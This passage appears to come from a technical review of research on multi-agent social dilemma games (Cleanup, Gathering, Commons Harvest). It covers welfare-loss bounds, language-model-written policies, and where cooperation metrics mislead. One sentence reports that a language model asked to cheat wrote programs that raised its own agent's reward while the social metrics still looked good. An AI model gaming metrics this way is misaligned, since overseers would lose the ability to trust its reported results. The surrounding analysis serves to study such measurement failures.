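Here $w$ is the agents' average payoff and $w_\star$ is the highest attainable average. $w_0$ is the lowest average at any Nash equilibrium, where every agent makes the best choice for itself. $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest average that agents with the group's actual skill could get. $C$ measures how well the agents cooperate, from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss from individual mistakes, and the second is the loss from selfish incentives that the agents fail to overcome.

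The bound works equally well with totals. If the selfish agents who reach 40 when 120 is attainable don't cooperate at all, the loss of 80 could have quite different causes.

| Return of fully competent selfish agents | Lost to selfish incentives | Lost to individual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 10 |
| 110 | 10 | 70 |

Collective return is 40 in both cases. In the first, better learners would barely help, and the group needs different incentives. In the second, better learners would recover most of the loss even if they remained selfish.

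To apply this split to a SocialJax game, researchers would first need a good estimate of the best attainable return, but training gives only a lower bound. They would also need to measure each agent's individual skill, which they could do by freezing the other agents' policies and training replacements for that agent to find the highest and lowest returns available in its position. If those are 10 and 2 and the agent gets 8, it earns 6 of the 8 points that depend on its own choices, so its capability is 0.75. If the replacement trained for the highest return is weak, the agent would look more capable than it is.

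Finally, researchers would need the return of competent selfish agents. They could train many groups from different starting points and keep only those in which no agent gains from retraining. The lowest return among these groups would be an estimate of $w_0$, though the training runs might miss a worse equilibrium.

SocialJax's published comparison covers groups with different rewards but doesn't include these tests. Sourbut and colleagues point out that agents have to be observed both alone and together, because an agent can be good at pursuing its own goals and bad at cooperating, or the reverse. They leave Markov games to future work. Their experiments used randomly generated games with at most 10,000 outcomes, and even there they found capability much harder to estimate than differences in preferences.

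A high capability score wouldn't guarantee a small loss, either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, competent agents reach the ideal outcome, but arbitrarily small individual mistakes can leave the group close to the worst one. Commons Harvest has a similar weakness. An agent that carelessly eats the last apple in a patch loses little but stops the patch from regrowing for everyone.

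## Policies written by language models

The agents in SocialJax learned their policies over many episodes, as weights in a neural network. Gallego had language models write the policies as short Python programs instead. He also put the social metrics to a new use, as feedback to the models on their drafts.

### One program for ten agents

A program takes the current state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action. All ten agents run the same program, but they can behave differently because each has its own number. Each run goes as follows:

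1. The language model reads a description of the game and an example program that walks to the nearest apple. It then writes a first program.
2. Software rejects forbidden commands and runs the program for 50 steps to catch crashes.
3. Ten copies of the program play episodes of 1,000 steps from five random starts.
4. The model reads its program and the results, and writes a revision. It does this three times.

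In one condition, the results given to the model consist only of the average reward per agent. In the other, they also include efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a one-line definition of each. The instruction in both conditions is to maximise reward per agent.

The model already has the average reward per agent, and efficiency (U) is the same quantity on a different scale. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, an average reward of 275 per agent is a U of 2.75. Only the other three metrics give the model new information.

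Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three runs for each combination of model, game and condition. His Gathering follows the 2017 rules on a larger map, with about 120 places where apples grow. His Cleanup differs from the original in two ways. An agent loses 1 point for each cleaning shot, so an agent that only cleans finishes below zero. The penalty beam takes 50 points from its target and also removes the target for 25 steps, so a hit lowers both U and peace (P).

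### Results with and without the metrics

The table gives Gallego's averages, including those for two comparison policies that no language model wrote. The Q-learner is a simple learning algorithm that uses a few hand-picked features of the map. The nearest-apple program never cleans or shoots.

| Game | Policy | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Gemini, with metrics | 4.59 | 0.97 | 503 |
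| | Gemini, reward only | 4.58 | 0.97 | 503 |
| | Claude, with metrics | 3.53 | 0.84 | 453 |
| | Claude, reward only | 3.47 | 0.72 | 403 |
| | Q-learner | 0.77 | 0.83 | 508 |
| | Nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.54 | 490 |
| Cleanup | Gemini, with metrics | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
| | Gemini, reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| | Claude, with metrics | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |
| | Claude, reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
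| | Claude, first draft | −1.01 | −3.06 | 137 |
| | Q-learner | −0.16 | 0.20 | 209 |
| | Nearest apple | 0.10 | 0.61 | 16 |

Gemini's programs collected 54% more reward in Cleanup when Gemini was given the metrics. The metrics made no difference in Gathering, where little improvement was possible. About 120 apples that each return after 25 steps supply at most 4.8 apples per step, and Gemini's programs were already collecting about 95% of that. Because this maximum follows from the game's rules, it can serve as the reference level, and the avoidable welfare loss is at most about 0.2 apples per step.

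The gain in Cleanup is uncertain because the two conditions' results overlap and each had only three runs. U ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with the metrics and from 1.16 to 2.57 without them. Even if all three runs in one condition had scored higher than all three in the other, such a split would occur by chance one time in ten.

Gallego's follow-up paper, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, gives another reason for caution. Every run in it started from his earlier feedback with all four metrics. At that starting point, Gemini's programs averaged a U of 1.93 in Cleanup and Claude's averaged 0.86. Gemini's average is much closer to its old reward-only result (1.79) than to the earlier 2.75, and Claude's is below its old reward-only result (1.14). Other settings may have changed between the two papers, so this isn't a clean replication, but it suggests that averages can vary between batches of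 runs by as much as the claimed effect.

### Too little and too much cleaning

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to what he calls feedback aliasing. In Cleanup, total reward is highest at an intermediate number of cleaners. If there are too few, the river gets dirty and the apples stop growing, and if there are too many, cleaning loses more reward than the extra apples add. Both mistakes can give the same average reward, although they need opposite corrections.

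Here is an invented example with ten agents.

| | Too little cleaning | Too much cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 1, finishing at −100 | 6, finishing at −200 each |
| Pickers | 9, finishing at about 122 each | 4, finishing at 550 each |
| Average reward | 100 | 100 |
| Equality (E) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Average step at which pickers eat | 200 | 500 |

A score of 100 alone doesn't show whether the model should add or remove cleaners. If the feedback also shows that the apples ran out early, the model should add some. If it shows very low equality and a steady supply of apples, the model should remove some. According to Gallego, Gathering doesn't have this ambiguity because the agents only have to stop getting in each other's way.

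The argument is plausible, but sustainability (S) may be a worse guide than claimed. S is undefined for the six full-time cleaners, who never receive a positive reward. If the software enters zero for them, S is 0.4 × 500, or 200, in the right-hand column and 180 in the left-hand column. The two mistakes would then have almost the same S, and only E would distinguish them.

The model can also read its own program, which shows how many agents are allowed to clean, so it always has evidence besides the average reward.

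The experiment also does not isolate the cause, because the models in the metrics condition received numbers and definitions together. The definitions alone might have helped, since one of them describes sustainability as long-term apple availability, which hints at preserving the apples. A third condition, with the definitions but no numbers, would test this. Showing one metric at a time would test whether S and E have the effects that Gallego attributes to them. He leaves such intermediate levels of feedback to future work.

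### Territories and combat routines

One of the programs Gallego inspected, produced with the metrics in Gathering runs, assigns each agent the squares it can reach before any other agent. The agent never fires, and it goes to the nearest apple in its own territory or waits where one will soon grow back. If its territory has neither, it takes any apple it can reach.

A program from the reward-only condition also divides the map, into ten vertical strips, but it includes instructions for fighting:

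- Fire if the shot would complete a tag.
- Turn once if that would line up such a shot.
- Chase a wounded rival within eight squares.
- Fire a first shot at any rival within two squares.
- Flee when one more hit would mean removal.

All ten agents run these instructions against one another, as the model's prompt specified. If the goal is a high average score, making the agents shoot each other doesn't help in this game, because apples return on a timer no matter who eats them. The shots would harm their targets at a loss to the shooter, and the wasted time would be an avoidable welfare loss, but both would result from a mistake by the one model that wrote the code for all ten agents, rather than from clashing interests.

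We can't tell from a program's combat instructions how often its agents fought. If they kept to their strips, they may rarely have come within range. The peace metric would help, because it falls when agents spend time in time-out. Models in the metrics condition saw it after every draft, but Gallego leaves it out of his results table, so readers can't check whether agents running the reward-only programs fought more. This is one of his main explanations for those programs' lower scores. Fighting can't have lowered Gemini's scores much, because its reward-only programs collected nearly every apple.

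The prompt's definition of peace also differs from the formula. The prompt describes peace as the number of agents not involved in attacks with the beam, but the formula counts an agent as peaceful however often it tags others, as long as it is never hit.

In Cleanup, the reward-only program lets only four of the ten agents clean. Each starts when waste passes a fixed threshold, which ranges from 15% to 45% of the river depending on the agent. The program from the metrics condition assigns more cleaners as pollution rises. It also searches for the position from which one shot removes the most waste. This search probably raised the reward too, and it has little to do with knowing whether there were too many or too few cleaners.

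### Good scores for bad outcomes

In several cases in Gallego's table, two metrics rank the same pair of groups in opposite orders. In Gathering, for example, the Q-learner has the highest S but earns about a sixth of the reward that Gemini's programs earn. This can happen because a group can collect apples steadily while missing most of them.

In Cleanup, the nearest-apple program has an E of 0.61, higher than the 0.54 of Gemini's best programs. Its ten agents eat the first apples, never clean, and finish with a combined total of about 100 points, compared with 2,750 for Gemini's agents. Peace is also at its maximum because no agent shoots. Two of the four metrics are therefore favourable even though the group has lost more than 96% of the reward it could have had. The problem is visible in S, which is 16 in this case.

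Negative equality (E), which the original formula allows when some returns are below zero, is common in the Cleanup results. Claude's first drafts had an average E of −3.06, and the lowest value was −15.9. Such a value is a poor measure of how far apart the agents were. For example, if five agents finish at 174 each and five at −164, the total is only 50 and E is −15.9. If each agent had 100 points more, the gaps between them would be the same, but E would be about 0.2.

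Some of the E values are hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives an E of 1 or more when a group's total is negative. The Q-learner's U in Cleanup was always negative, ranging from −0.28 to −0.06, yet its E ranged from −0.37 to 1.00. These values may be averages over episodes with positive and negative totals, or the software may handle negative totals differently. Either way, E in this table is more useful for spotting that something went wrong than for comparing programs.

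A perfect E can be just as misleading. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote a Cleanup program that made the agents fire the cleaning beam continually and collect no apples. E was 1.00 because every agent lost the same 1,000 points, while U was −10. A footnote attributes the perfect E to rewards near zero, which fits the corresponding row for Gathering but not the one for Cleanup.

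Gallego also found that a language model asked to cheat could write programs that raised its agent's reward while the social metrics improved. Good scores on every metric therefore don't prove that the agents played by the rules.

### Fixed cleaners and rotating cleaners

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* adds the return of the worst-off agent as a metric, which is easier to interpret when returns are negative. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions for the model that wrote the policies. It kept a change only if the policies then scored higher on a chosen objective, either U or the worst-off agent's return.

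| Cleanup, by model and objective | U | E | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude, efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude, worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

The two Gemini rows differ by about 1% in U. In the first, the same agents clean throughout the episode and finish far below zero. In the second, the agents take turns cleaning on a schedule, and all of them finish near 300. The coding agent added an explicit way to share the cleaning in all four runs that aimed to raise the worst-off agent's score. It did so in none of the four runs that aimed to raise efficiency, although its instructions were otherwise the same.

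By the Pareto standard, the first row is not an avoidable loss relative to the second, because some agents would earn less under the timetable. The first row's average is about 320 points and the cleaners earned less than that, so other agents must have earned more. U is nearly the same in both rows, while E and the worst-off agent's return differ.

The −211 also shows how far this set-up is from a real social dilemma. An agent that stood still for the whole episode would finish at 0, so an agent maximising only its own reward would not keep cleaning for −211. These agents do so because they all follow one program written for them. The paper acknowledges that a single shared program turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. High scores in these experiments are therefore evidence that language models can plan a division of labour, but not that separate agents, each working for itself,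 would agree to one.

Both papers have the same single author, and no independent group appears to have repeated the results. In both, every program can read the complete map, and every agent meets only copies of itself, as in Melting Pot's universalization mode. Neither paper includes Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar agents. The Q-learner is a weak baseline for reinforcement learning, so beating it by a factor of six doesn't establish that written programs beat well-trained networks.

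Gemma, the smallest model, produced an odd result. Its programs reached a U of 0.87 when the coding agent aimed for efficiency, but 1.71 when it aimed to help the worst-off agent. The paper suggests that a timetable for sharing the work gave a weak model a structure it could follow. Each objective was run only once, so the difference could also be due to luck, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

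### Language models that choose each move

Language models can also play these games, choosing an action at each turn. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to play in groups of seven. A model picks from a list of currently possible actions, such as eating a particular apple, and ordinary code carries out the steps. Each agent has its own set of trainable weights, and all the agents learn from the group's total reward.

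In Commons Harvest, Mao and Perrault counted the apples eaten and the patches left alive. Untrained models ate about 77 apples per episode and had stripped all six patches by around step 200. After training, the group ate about 98 apples, and about 2.5 patches were still alive when the episode ended at step 400. Roughly two agents harvested while the others waited.

The number of apples picked rose by 28%, but this figure leaves out most of the change in the orchard. U doesn't include apples left on the trees at the last step, however valuable they would be if the game went on. If two of seven agents each do half the picking, E is only 2/7, or 0.29. This arrangement is sensible when the group shares its reward, but it would leave five agents with nothing if each kept what it picked.

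Mao and Perrault also ran each trained agent alone, a test that could help in other games. In a cooking game where either cook could do every job, the pair delivered about 6.8 soups, but 72% of one cook's choices were to wait. Alone, one cook delivered 4 soups and the other delivered 2. In a kitchen where neither cook could finish a soup without the other, the pair delivered 7.6 soups, and neither cook delivered any alone. The two pairs' totals are similar, but only the second pair depended on working together.

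A higher return can also come more from skill at the game than from restraint. In OpenHarvest, where an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, Guo and colleagues report the return per agent and the points per apple. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly how many apples each agent ate.

| Team of five | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | about 16 |
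| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | about 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | about 14 |

Claude's agents had a 63% higher return than Gemma's but ate only about 18% more apples. Most of the difference in return came from eating apples at the ripeness stage that gave the most reward, and less of it came from keeping the orchard alive. The two are related, because waiting for an apple to ripen works only if no other agent takes it first, but the difference in return still doesn't measure cooperation alone.

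To draw Schelling diagrams for their games, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. This avoids the behavioural thresholds used in 2017, but the cooperator and defector labels then depend on the agents following their instructions. In OpenHarvest, the self-interested agents earned more however many of the others were cooperative. In OpenCleanup, agents had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear. An agent gained by exploiting four cooperators, but a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than it would have by defecting too, because someone has to clean before anyone eats.

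The main results for OpenHarvest do not include a count of attacks, but the models did attack one another. In an example prompt from a GPT-6-Sol team, other agents had sent one player back to a starting position three times within the first 40 steps, and that player had planned a shot of its own by step 10. In the mixed team, Claude's agent tried to stop the worst over-harvester and wrote afterwards, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." These single examples show that the models used the beam, but not how often. Counting zaps by whether the target had been stripping a patch would show how much of the shooting was meant to protect the apples.
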